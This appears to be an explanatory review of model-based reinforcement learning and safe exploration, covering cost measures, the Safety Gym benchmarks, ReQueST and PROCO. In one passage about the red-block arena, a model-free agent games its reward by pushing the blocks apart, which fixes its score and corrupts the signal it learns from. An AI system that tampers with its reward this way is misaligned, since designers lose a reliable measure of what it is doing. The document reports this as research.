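# Sample efficiency and safety when a learned dynamics model replaces direct interaction with the environment

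## Learning from a model instead of from the environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by acting, observing the results and receiving a numerical score. In the simplest form, the agent learns only from real experience. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model that predicts what each action leads to. The agent can plan with this model or practise inside it, so it may need fewer actions in the real environment. The approach is also attractive for safety because the agent's mistakes inside the model cause no damage.

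An agent without a learned dynamics model has to meet a danger before it can learn to avoid it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that has to drive off a cliff to learn about the danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, attributes the problem to exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn more. Bad exploration loses points in an Atari game, but it can crash a robot helicopter. Two common exploration rules, epsilon-greedy and R-max, do not account for this risk. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks an action at random, and R-max treats untried actions as promising. Engineers can often guard against a particular danger by hand, for instance by making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works when the dangers are few and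 the designers know them all, but designers are unlikely to be able to list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid.

### The terms, on one example

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a walkway to a door ten steps away, with a wall on its right and a drop on its left. It can step forward, left or right, or wait. Stepping right leaves it where it was, while stepping left sends it over the edge and ends the episode (one attempt at the task).

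The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the robot's position. The policy, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. The reward is the score for each step, say 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, and the return is the total reward over the episode. The cost is a separate number assigned to harmful events, here 1 for a fall.

A designer could do without the separate number and simply subtract falls from the reward, but the size of the penalty is then hard to choose. Rahtz and colleagues gave an ordinary agent a penalty of 1 for falling off an edge and it learned the task. With penalties of 5 and 10, training did not converge. The standard alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer states a limit instead of a price:

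$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many episodes in which the agent follows $\pi$. The safety budget is $d$. With $d = 0.01$, the robot may fall on at most one trip in a hundred on average, and the best policy is the one that delivers the most within that limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards slightly by a discount factor. The constraint applies only to the policy that solves the problem, so it does not limit the harm at issue here, which is the falls that happen while the agent is still looking for that policy.

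A dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. A world model usually predicts more. Under the definition in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the model takes an action and an internal state that summarises what the agent has seen so far. It then gives probabilities for the next internal state, the next observation (such as a camera image), the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of the episode. Many working models omit some of these outputs, such as the safety cost.

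### The two loops

A model-free agent learns its policy directly from real experience:

1. Observe the present state.
2. Choose an action with the current policy, or now and then at random.
3. Take that action in the real environment and note the next state, the reward and the cost.
4. Adjust the policy in the light of the result, and go back to step 1.

On the walkway, the robot discovers the drop at step 3, by falling. If it stores its knowledge in a table with one entry per position and action, a fall from the third position doesn't change its behaviour at the fourth, so it may have to fall once from each. A neural network would apply some of what it learned at one position to the others. Even then, the robot keeps falling after it has learned to avoid the drop if it still takes random actions. If it takes one time in ten, choosing among the four actions, each step has a 2.5% chance of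 sending it over the edge, and more than a fifth of its trips end in the drop. The designer can switch off the randomness after training, but by then the robot has fallen many times.

A model-based agent puts the model between experience and policy:

1. Collect some real steps.
2. Fit a dynamics model to the record of all real steps so far.
3. Generate imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions that the model produces, and use them to choose actions or to improve the policy.
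4. Act in the real environment, add what happens to the record, and go back to step 2.

The robot can still fall at steps 1 and 4. The gain comes at step 3, where a model that has learned the pattern from one or two recorded falls can generate thousands of others, from every position on the walkway, and the policy can learn from them without breaking another robot. But if the robot has never stepped left, the model has no basis for predicting a drop there and may well predict more floor.

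### Three uses of a model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can enter into decisions: planning, learning from imagined experience, and evaluation.

In planning, the agent consults the model each time it has to act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, an agent that starts by proposing many candidate sequences of actions. It runs each sequence through an ensemble of five neural networks, all trained on resampled versions of the same data, and averages the predicted reward over 20 simulated copies of the current state. It then draws new candidates close to the ones that scored well and repeats the process. Finally, it executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state and plans again. PETS uses this planner as its policy and has no separate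 policy network. Frequent replanning limits how long the agent relies on any single prediction, though the agent of Rahtz and colleagues takes 50 actions before it replans.

The agent can instead train a policy on imagined rollouts and afterwards act without planning. Dreamer, introduced by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues in *Dream to Control* (2019), compresses camera images into a compact internal state and predicts future states in that form, which takes little enough computation to run thousands of rollouts in parallel. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has actually visited. Because every part of the model is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the policy would change the predicted reward, and it adjusts the policy to increase that reward. A second network estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout, so that training also accounts for long-term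 consequences. The trained policy chooses actions quickly, but it keeps whatever false regularities the model had.

Evaluation means running a complete policy inside the model before using it in the real environment. On the walkway, a developer could simulate a thousand deliveries, count the predicted falls and reject the policy if they exceed the allowed number. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system under test and whether its simulated conditions cover the real ones. A policy trained inside a model will tend to pass a test inside the same model, so an evaluator needs its own data or its own checks against reality.

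### Model first, or turn by turn

Like the model-based loop above, most published methods alternate between real and imagined experience. Dreamer, for example, learns a dynamics model, improves its policy in imagination, acts for one real episode with some noise added to its actions, stores the result and repeats. Partly trained policies therefore act repeatedly in the real environment, but each round collects data from the states the current policy visits, which exposes the model's errors there.

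The other arrangement is to finish the model before the agent acts for itself. Rahtz and colleagues had 20 contractors steer an agent around a 3D arena for 160 person-hours, fitted a dynamics model to the recordings, and had people mark clips generated by the model as good or bad. Their agent acted for itself only after these steps. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, followed the same order on a much larger scale with Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised entirely inside its own model. They chose this setting partly because running a half-trained agent on a physical robot is often unsafe. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of cases and a diamond, a later milestone that takes an experienced human about 20 minutes, in 0.7%. No earlier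 agent had obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone. The success rate for diamonds is still low, however, and an agent that is not allowed to act until training is over cannot collect the experience it lacks.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The alternating loop goes back at least to Dyna, which Richard Sutton presented in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton applied the same learning rule to real steps and to hypothetical steps drawn from a learned model, and tested this on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. Without hypothetical steps, the agent learned about one more square on each early trip, working back from the goal. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Dyna took the hypothetical steps in the background, and according to *Dyna, an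 Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, no planning comes between perception and action.

A machine with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list in a table, as one can for a maze. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) modelled such systems with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that gives a margin of uncertainty with every prediction, and carried that uncertainty through the whole forecast when it scored a policy. It learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real motorised cart from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. Deisenroth and Rasmussen wanted data efficiency because cheap robots wear out.

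Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulates, and they model abrupt events poorly, such as a foot striking the ground. PETS replaced them with an ensemble of neural networks. On half-cheetah, a standard simulated running task, it needed 8 times fewer real steps than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free algorithms. Dreamer then applied model-based learning to camera images. It averaged 823 points over 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million real steps, while the best model-free agent in the comparison averaged 786 after 100 million.

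These papers measured learning speed and return but did not count harm. The safety argument came separately, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed "simulated exploration" in 2016. Under this proposal, agents explore as much as possible in simulation, learn there what is dangerous, and then follow a more conservative policy in the real world. The paper adds that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. The proposal covers simulators in general, including those that engineers write by hand, whereas a learned model also needs real data before it can simulate anything. Wang and colleagues note that the development of more capable world models does not by itself establish that safety has improved.

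### Two claims, and the data behind the model

The hope that models make learning safer involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a model-based agent does less harm during training than a model-free agent on the same task, counting every real step before the final policy is fixed. The second is that, under the same safety budget, its final policy achieves at least as high a return as the model-free agent's.

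Safe training and good final performance don't guarantee each other. A robot that never leaves the start of the walkway won't fall but won't deliver anything, and one that delivers perfectly may have fallen two hundred times while learning. Taking fewer real steps doesn't guarantee less harm either. Total harm is the number of real steps multiplied by the average harm per step, and a model that shortens training could also send the agent into more harmful situations. Model-based methods also had a discouraging performance record before 2018. Chua and colleagues describe them as quick to learn but prone to settle on worse policies than model-free methods.

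Both claims face the difficulty that the model's training data must come from the environment. PILCO begins with random control signals, PETS with one trial under a random controller, and Dreamer with a batch of random episodes. On the walkway, a robot acting randomly would step left one time in four. Dyna shows how an early model could make matters worse. In one version, Sutton set the model to predict that an untried action earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged, and added a bonus for actions that had not been tried for a long time. This helps the agent find shortcuts in a maze, but beside a drop the model would predict that the fatal step is harmless, and the bonus would encourage the agent to take it.

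Training the model on recordings of careful people avoids starting with random actions, but someone still has to act in the real environment. In the arena with a cliff edge, Rahtz and colleagues' agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events over all of training than a model-free agent, and most of the remaining events were contractors falling while they recorded the data.

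## Counting the harm done during learning

When Rahtz and colleagues counted unsafe events in their arena, they included falls by the contractors who recorded the data. If they had started counting only when the agent first acted for itself, the same experiment would have looked much safer. Every figure for harm during training depends on which events researchers count as harmful, when they start counting, and how they combine thousands of small numbers into one. A different choice can reverse the ranking of two methods.

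### What carries a cost

Someone has to define a cost function before harm can be counted. The designer of the walkway assigned a cost of 1 to a fall and 0 to scraping along the wall, so a robot that ruins its casing on every trip but never falls has a total cost of zero. Standard test environments contain similar decisions. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, includes a navigation task with a fragile vase. Hitting the vase adds to the cost in the harder version of the task but not in the easier one.

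How heavily each unsafe step counts also matters. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, each step scores 1 if the robot did anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so a step inside a marked danger zone counts as much as a collision with a moving object. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes counting the violations of each constraint separately, so that a drop in one kind of harm cannot hide a rise in another.

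### Ways to add it up

Suppose a training run has $N$ real steps, with cost $c_i$ at step $i$ and total cost $C_k$ in episode $k$. Researchers can describe its safety in at least six ways.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | $J_c(\pi)$, the average of $C_k$ over many episodes with the same policy $\pi$ |
| Worst episode in training | $\max_k C_k$ |
| Total cost over training | $H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$ |
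| Cost rate | $\rho = H/N$ |
| Per-state constraint | $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)] \le d$ in every state $s$ |
| Cost of the final policy alone | $J_c(\pi_{\text{final}})$, measured after learning ends |

These measures often disagree, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) found when they compared five model-free algorithms in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. In one task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals around danger zones, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within the budget, had the lowest cost rate of the five, at 0.01 per step, but its final policy had a cost of 42.6 per episode. In another task, a one-legged robot hops under a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost rate of 0.17 per step in this task, but its final policy had a cost of only 15.1 per episode,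 so evaluating the final policy alone would miss the cost incurred during training.

The worse half of CPO's test episodes had an average cost of 85.2, exactly twice the overall average of 42.6, so the other half must have had no cost. An average over the worst share of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk. It is steadier than the cost of the single worst episode, which depends heavily on luck and tends to rise with the length of the run, because a longer run has more chances to go badly wrong.

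Cost per episode is also unreliable when failure ends the episode. The cost of a trip along the walkway never exceeds 1, however soon the robot falls. The hopping robot's episodes can also end early, and Eckel and colleagues warn that an algorithm with short episodes can look safer than it is.

They propose measuring how long violations last. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average the worst tenth of these values over a third of the training run. In a task where the agent has to skirt a forbidden zone, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer. The new measure can also miss unsafe behavior. TRPO-Lagrangian had the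 lowest score on that task, 0.19, but it took the shortest route, straight through the forbidden zone, and ended with a policy well over the budget.

### Soft and hard limits

A soft limit permits a bounded amount of harm, while a hard limit forbids it altogether. The budget in a constrained Markov decision process is soft unless the designer sets it to zero. With the usual Safety Gym budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot may do something unsafe in one step out of forty. If it reached that limit in every episode of a 10-million-step training run, it would take 250,000 unsafe steps without exceeding the budget.

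Several formulations are stricter. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. A per-state constraint applies to each state separately, so a long safe stretch cannot offset a dangerous moment, and with $d = 0$ it becomes a hard limit. The model-based agent in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) keeps its expected cost within the budget, but the paper acknowledges that many real applications need safety in every state. Even research that aims at per-state safety may report sums. For example, *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) scores its agent by cost per episode and total violations over training.

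A limit may apply only to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during learning. The second requirement, which As, Krause and Sukhija impose, is much harder to meet because the agent must judge each policy before trying it. Some theoretical work takes a middle course and bounds the accumulated violation, or regret, so that violations must become rarer as learning proceeds.

### Real steps times cost per step

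Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate as the measure of safety during training. It includes everything the agent did and allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. It is also easy to check against a budget $d$, because the average training episode met the limit if the cost rate times the episode length is at most $d$. Ray and colleagues concede that a very long run can dilute a bad start, and that a run whose cost varies wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

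For comparing model-based with model-free learning, the cost rate has a more serious drawback. Rearranging its definition gives

$$\underbrace{H}_{\text{total harm}} = \underbrace{N}_{\text{real steps}} \times \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{average cost per step}}$$

and dividing by $N$ removes the very thing a model is supposed to save. Sample efficiency lowers $N$, even when the agent is no more careful at any given step. Constraints lower $\rho$, and so does pessimism, which means judging a policy's safety by the worst model still consistent with the data. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) try to lower both in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their model-based agent adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever its model is uncertain.

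An invented example shows how much the conclusion can depend on how harm is counted. A model-free agent trains for 10 million real steps at an average safety cost of 0.02 per step. A model-based agent needs only 500,000 steps but averages 0.05. That count excludes 200,000 steps of initial data, which its developers collected at an average cost of 0.06. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is 25 per episode.

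| Invented example | Model-free | Model-based, as counted | Model-based, with first data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |
| Cost per step | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Cost per episode | 20 | 50 | 53 |
| Total cost | 200,000 | 25,000 | 37,000 |

The model-based agent has two and a half times the cost rate, and its average training episode incurs twice the budgeted cost, but its total cost is only an eighth as large. If each unit of cost is a broken part or an injured person, the total is the right measure, and the model-based agent is clearly preferable.

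The initial data add 12,000 to the total, an increase of almost half, but barely change the cost rate. The model-based agent still does better, though by a factor of about five instead of eight. An omission of this size is realistic. In *ACTSAFE* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues allow a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which the agent is not penalised for unsafe behaviour, and Ma and colleagues start their agent with data from a random policy.

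The harm per step and the number of steps affect each other. A cautious agent may avoid the situations that would teach it most, and if it halves the harm per step but needs three times as many steps, it does more harm in total. Ray and colleagues consider model-based methods promising partly because model-free agents that do not store past experience have to keep having accidents to learn from them.

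Stopping training early can reduce total cost, so a fair comparison needs a common end point, such as reaching the same return. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) add up the reward an agent loses before it converges. They treat it as converged once more than half of its recent episodes come close to the best performance of any algorithm. Researchers could add up cost in the same way.

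Finally, a comparison also needs the cost of the final policy, because an agent can keep incurring cost after training. In the invented example, the model-based agent incurs 163,000 fewer units of cost during training than the model-free agent. If its final policy incurs 0.01 more units per step, 16.3 million steps of use cancel that difference.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on safe learning comes from a few simulated environments. One of them, Safety Gym, has three robots: Point, which moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Their tasks are to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Safety Gym records a safety violation when a robot enters a danger zone, touches a vase or pillar, presses the wrong button, or hits a moving obstacle called a gremlin. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by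 memorising a route. Eighteen of the Safety Gym environments have safety constraints, at two levels of difficulty.

Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs of each experiment. They measured return, cost per episode and cost rate. Under their ranking rule, any agent that breaks the budget is worse than every agent that keeps to it. Between two compliant agents with equally many real steps, one wins if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. This second comparison does not apply to a model-based run and a model-free run twenty times as long, because their step counts differ.

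In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the collection with a racing car, an ant-like walker, speed limits, tasks with several agents, more realistic camera images, and a pair of robot hands that must throw and catch a ball without overextending a finger. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) used this benchmark to test *SafeDreamer*, a safety-constrained version of Dreamer. The budget is again 25, but the main tables in *Safety-Gymnasium* report how trained policies score in separate test episodes. Those tables therefore rank final policies, and a method could come first despite doing a lot of harm during training.

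The Real-World RL suite, described by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, takes ordinary simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid walk, and adds difficulties that engineers meet in practice, including delays, scarce data and safety constraints. Its two baseline agents are both model-free and train for 30,000 episodes. Because real systems do not have separate training and evaluation environments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues normally evaluate the same policy that is learning. This is closer to training a physical machine, where a test episode can do as much damage as a training episode.

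In all these environments, a low cost is hard to interpret without the return. *HASARD* (2025), a newer benchmark in which agents see through a camera, reports results for an agent that subtracts a weighted cost from its reward. Across the four weights tested, lower cost came with lower reward.

### Rare and irreversible harm

Safety Gym resets between episodes, so a vase broken in one is whole again in the next. Its danger zones are circles on the floor, and a robot that enters one carries on with its task undamaged. Such environments are suitable for studying frequent, minor and repairable harm, but of little use for studying accidents that destroy the robot or kill someone, because nothing that happens in one episode limits what the agent can do in the next.

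Some researchers define safety as reversibility, meaning that an agent can always return to its earlier state. Ray and colleagues reject this as a general definition because it also rules out good but irreversible actions. Their objection is sound, but it leaves open how to count irreversible harm, and averaging that harm is a poor method. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates constrained learning with a self-driving car whose designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and raises the penalty for collisions until the car meets that rate. This is reasonable for scratched bumpers, but few people would accept a rate of fatal crashes merely because the average stayed within the limit.

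Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 episodes, and the designer assigns each catastrophe a penalty of one million. This adds only 10 to the expected penalty per episode, so the policy can still satisfy a limit of 25. A training run of 10,000 episodes also has about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, in which case the recorded penalty would be zero.

Small tests have the same problem with much more common failures. Eckel and colleagues tested their final policies on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 10 episodes in each of three runs. Even 30 independent episodes without an accident would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an accident in almost one episode in ten. The benchmarks also omit some kinds of harm entirely. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover the safety of people working alongside a machine, and that its results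 may not carry over to complex real applications.

### What a trustworthy paper must state

A claim that a method learns more safely is hard to assess unless the paper gives:

1. the events that carry a cost, the size of each charge, and any hazards that go uncharged;
2. the budget, the episode length, and whether the limit applies to every policy used in training or only to the last;
3. the number of real steps and the total cost, counted from the first action that anyone took to collect data, including test episodes and the runs used to tune the algorithm;
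4. the cost over the course of training, with the worst episodes and the variation between runs;
5. the return and cost of the final policy, with the number of test episodes;
6. a separate count of irreversible or catastrophic events, and the highest rate of such events that the data cannot rule out.

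## Getting the first data for the model

The first data for the model might come from a robot moving at random on the walkway, a technician steering it with a joystick, or the logs of an older machine. The choice determines how much harm occurs before the agent starts to learn, how many hours people have to work, and which parts of the environment the model can predict.

### Where the data can come from

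| Source | Harm | Labour | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | High wherever hazards are close | Almost none | Good near the start, poor for anything that takes a purposeful sequence of actions |
| Warm-up period outside the safety count | As high as the policy that runs in it | Supervision, if the setting really is controlled | Depends on that policy |
| Careful human demonstrations | Human slips | High | Broad if people explore on purpose, thin beyond the hazards |
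| Logs of past operation | None that is new, though the logs may contain old accidents | Low | Whatever earlier operators happened to do |
| Hand-built simulator | None | Engineering time | Complete, but wrong wherever the simulator departs from reality |
| Prior policy, a cautious policy that someone already trusts | Low, if the trust is justified | Design and checking | Narrow |

Random exploration is simple but often the most harmful option. In the cliff-edge arena of Rahtz and colleagues, an agent that moved at random fell off in about half of its test episodes. Their dynamics model needed 15,000 recorded episodes, so collecting them with a random agent would have caused about 7,500 falls at the same rate. The model-free agent needed over 900 falls in its best case, so random data could easily have made the model-based method more harmful than the model-free one. Random movement can also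 yield little information. In a test by As and colleagues, an agent had to swing a pole upright on a cart with little guidance from the reward. Its random actions were unsafe and still did not produce a good dynamics model, because nothing steered it towards situations that the model predicted badly.

Harm done during a warm-up period still happens, but it isn't counted. ActSafe, the agent of As and colleagues, gets 200,000 uncounted steps because a neural network with random initial weights cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The warm-up stands in for data that a developer could collect under supervision. Every agent gets the same warm-up, so the comparison between them is fair, but their harm totals are too low. The warm-up makes up less than 5% of the data, but if an untrained agent does twenty times as much harm per step as a trained one, 5% of the steps contain about half of all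 the harm.

### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

If the robot on the walkway starts with no knowledge of its environment, it cannot know that any first action is safe. Each of its four actions would be fatal on some possible walkway and harmless on another, and without data the robot cannot tell which one it is on. Even waiting could be fatal, since the floor might be giving way.

The same argument applies to a pessimistic agent, which holds each policy to the budget under the worst model that might be true:

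$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dynamics $f$ that fit everything the agent knows, and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under $f$. With no data and no assumptions, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every conceivable environment. The left-hand side then equals the maximum possible cost for every policy, so no policy satisfies the condition. A guarantee therefore requires outside knowledge that either shrinks $\mathcal{M}$ or shows directly that some policy is safe.

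The safety proof for ActSafe (As et al.) makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget, which a developer might get from a simulator or from demonstrations. If that policy turns out to be unsafe, the guarantee fails from the first episode. The second is that the dynamics and the cost can change only so fast from one state to the next, so the agent can use safe experience in one state to learn about nearby states. This suits a swinging pendulum better than a walkway, where a few centimetres separate solid floor from a fall. If the limit were loose enough to allow for that edge, the agent could infer very little about nearby states.

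### ReQueST: a model before the agent acts

The closest test of learning a model before acting is ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that people should judge behaviour that has not happened yet. An agent first learns a dynamics model and uses it to generate imagined clips. A person labels the states in each clip, for example as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns to predict the labels. The algorithm then searches for new clips whose labels would be most informative, and the process repeats until the reward model is good enough for the agent to act on.

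The original version did not solve the problem of getting the first data. According to a summary in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), it trained its world model on data from random sampling in the environment and searched for clips by optimising four objectives. The tests used a simple navigation task and a two-dimensional car-racing game, and a program, not a person, supplied the labels. Rahtz and colleagues, at DeepMind and OpenAI, replaced the random data with recordings of people acting carefully, had people give the feedback, and moved to a more complex environment.

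The arena contains two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees a small first-person image and has up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds, to eat as many apples as it can. One version has no walls, and the episode ends if the agent falls off. The other has walls but contains two red blocks, and the distance between them sets the agent's reward. Pushing a block corrupts the reward signal, so any contact counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes. The apples are in the same places in all three, so the hazards are further from the agent's path in a larger arena.

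The contractors who recorded the first data had instructions to explore rather than win. They were asked to visit the edges, the gate and the middle, look at everything from many angles, eat the apples only some of the time, and above all avoid falling or touching a block. They recorded about 10 million frames in 160 person-hours. From these frames, the dynamics model learned to predict future images given a sequence of actions. Training scored its predictions up to 150 steps ahead so that long clips would stay coherent.

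One contractor then spent 10 hours giving feedback by drawing reward sketches. A reward sketch is a curve drawn with a mouse under a 50-frame clip to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. The curve rises as the agent gets nearer to an apple and drops immediately to its minimum when the agent comes too close to an edge or a block. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the next 200, the algorithm searched for action sequences that the reward model scored highest or lowest. If the reward model scored some kind of bad behaviour highly, it would show up in one of these clips, and the contractor could correct the score without the agent having to behave that way in the arena.

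Like PETS, the finished agent plans with its model and has no policy network. It compares 128 random action sequences of 100 steps and carries out the first half of the best one. This is slow, taking about 15 minutes of computing on 50 machines for one 15-second episode.

In the cliff-edge arena, the ReQueST agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average and the random agent ate 1. The model-free agent ate all 3, but it learned from the environment's true reward, which ReQueST never received. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and contractors' mistakes caused all the falls that remained. The model-free agent fell at least 900 times, so a twentyfold reduction still leaves at least 45 falls and a threefold reduction at least 300. Rahtz and colleagues did not try hard to prevent these mistakes, and they suggest paying contractors to be more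 careful. The mistakes would not add any harm if the recordings showed people doing work that they do anyway.

With the red blocks, the model-free agent hardly learned the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value until the end of the episode and hid the reward for eating apples. More experience could not have taught a model-free agent to avoid this harm, because the harmful act destroyed the signal it was learning from. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, though it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

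These figures may leave out some harm. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, but their training count for ReQueST includes only contractors' mistakes. They admit that choosing settings this way would not be possible in a real-world application. The results also vary less than they would in practice, because for each arena they trained the reward model three times but trained only one dynamics model. The results therefore do not show how much the outcome depends on who made the recordings. They also could not test the agent inside the dynamics model before releasing it, because the scenes it generated did not stay coherent for a whole episode.

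The amount of labour needed is harder to judge. Performance fell gradually when the models had less data, and beyond about 250 sketches more feedback brought no clear benefit, so the human judgements took less work than the recordings. The 160 hours of recording were feasible because almost anyone can walk around an arena, but few people can safely explore a helicopter's limits, and Rahtz and colleagues expect that aerobatics would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves.

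### The coverage dilemma

A model trained only on cautiously collected data may not predict a fall if the data contain none. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, call this a fundamental conflict, because an accurate world model requires encounters with potentially unsafe states, while avoiding those states perfectly requires complete knowledge of the hazards beforehand.

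Rahtz and colleagues tested whether ReQueST needed the contractors' accidents to train safe agents. They deleted every recording that contained a fall or a touched block, trained new dynamics models on the rest, collected new sketches on clips from those models, and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before in both versions of the arena, so the accidents were not needed.

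This worked because the agent learned about the hazard from the sketches, which gave the minimum score to any clip in which it came too close to the edge. The agent therefore turned back before reaching states for which its model had no data. The dynamics model had to predict only what approaching an edge looks like, and the remaining recordings showed this often because the contractors had instructions to go near edges. The method therefore depends on a visible margin between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between a firm grip and a broken cup.

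The problem is harder with logs of past operation, because nobody recorded them with exploration in mind. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing every unsafe step from the recordings. The remaining data still included safe states from which an unsafe one could no longer be avoided, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. In real data collection, an operator would step in at that point, and the log would end with what looks like an ordinary safe state.

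A policy that imitated the safe recordings exceeded the cost limit on all 17 tasks, as did FISOR, an existing offline method that normally learns from unsafe examples which states to avoid. FISOR's average cost was 10.7, on a scale where anything above 1 is unsafe.

The remedy that Xue and colleagues propose, PROCO, brings in the missing knowledge as text. A language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule, so that it also flags states close to a violation. PROCO checks this function against 100 unsafe samples, all of which it should flag, and against the safe recordings, of which it should flag only a limited share. If the function fails, the language model gets the results and tries again. Meanwhile an ensemble of dynamics models learns from the safe data and generates short imagined rollouts from recorded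 states. PROCO keeps the rollouts that end in a flagged state and works backwards from them to find the doomed states:

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{E}}\,\min_{a'}\,Q\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

The function $h(s)$ is positive if state $s$ is flagged and negative or zero otherwise, $\mathcal{E}$ is the ensemble, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. The minimum represents the assumption that the agent takes the best available escape, and the maximum over $\mathcal{E}$ represents the assumption that the least favourable model is the true one. A positive $Q(s,a)$ means that at least one model predicts the agent cannot avoid the danger after action $a$. The strict cost function helps because prediction errors grow with every imagined step, and flagging states earlier reduces how far ahead the models must predict.

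With PROCO added, FISOR stayed within the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost fell to 0.60. Its average return also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the lowest return in the recordings and 1 the highest. Some of the lost return came from unsafe behaviour and was not worth having, but on five of the 15 safe tasks the return was within 0.03 of zero, so the robot achieved almost nothing. Two other offline methods improved less, from 1 safe task to 12 and from 2 to 8. When Xue and colleagues left out the dynamics model and used only the stricter cost function, safety dropped considerably, so the imagined violations also contributed to safety.

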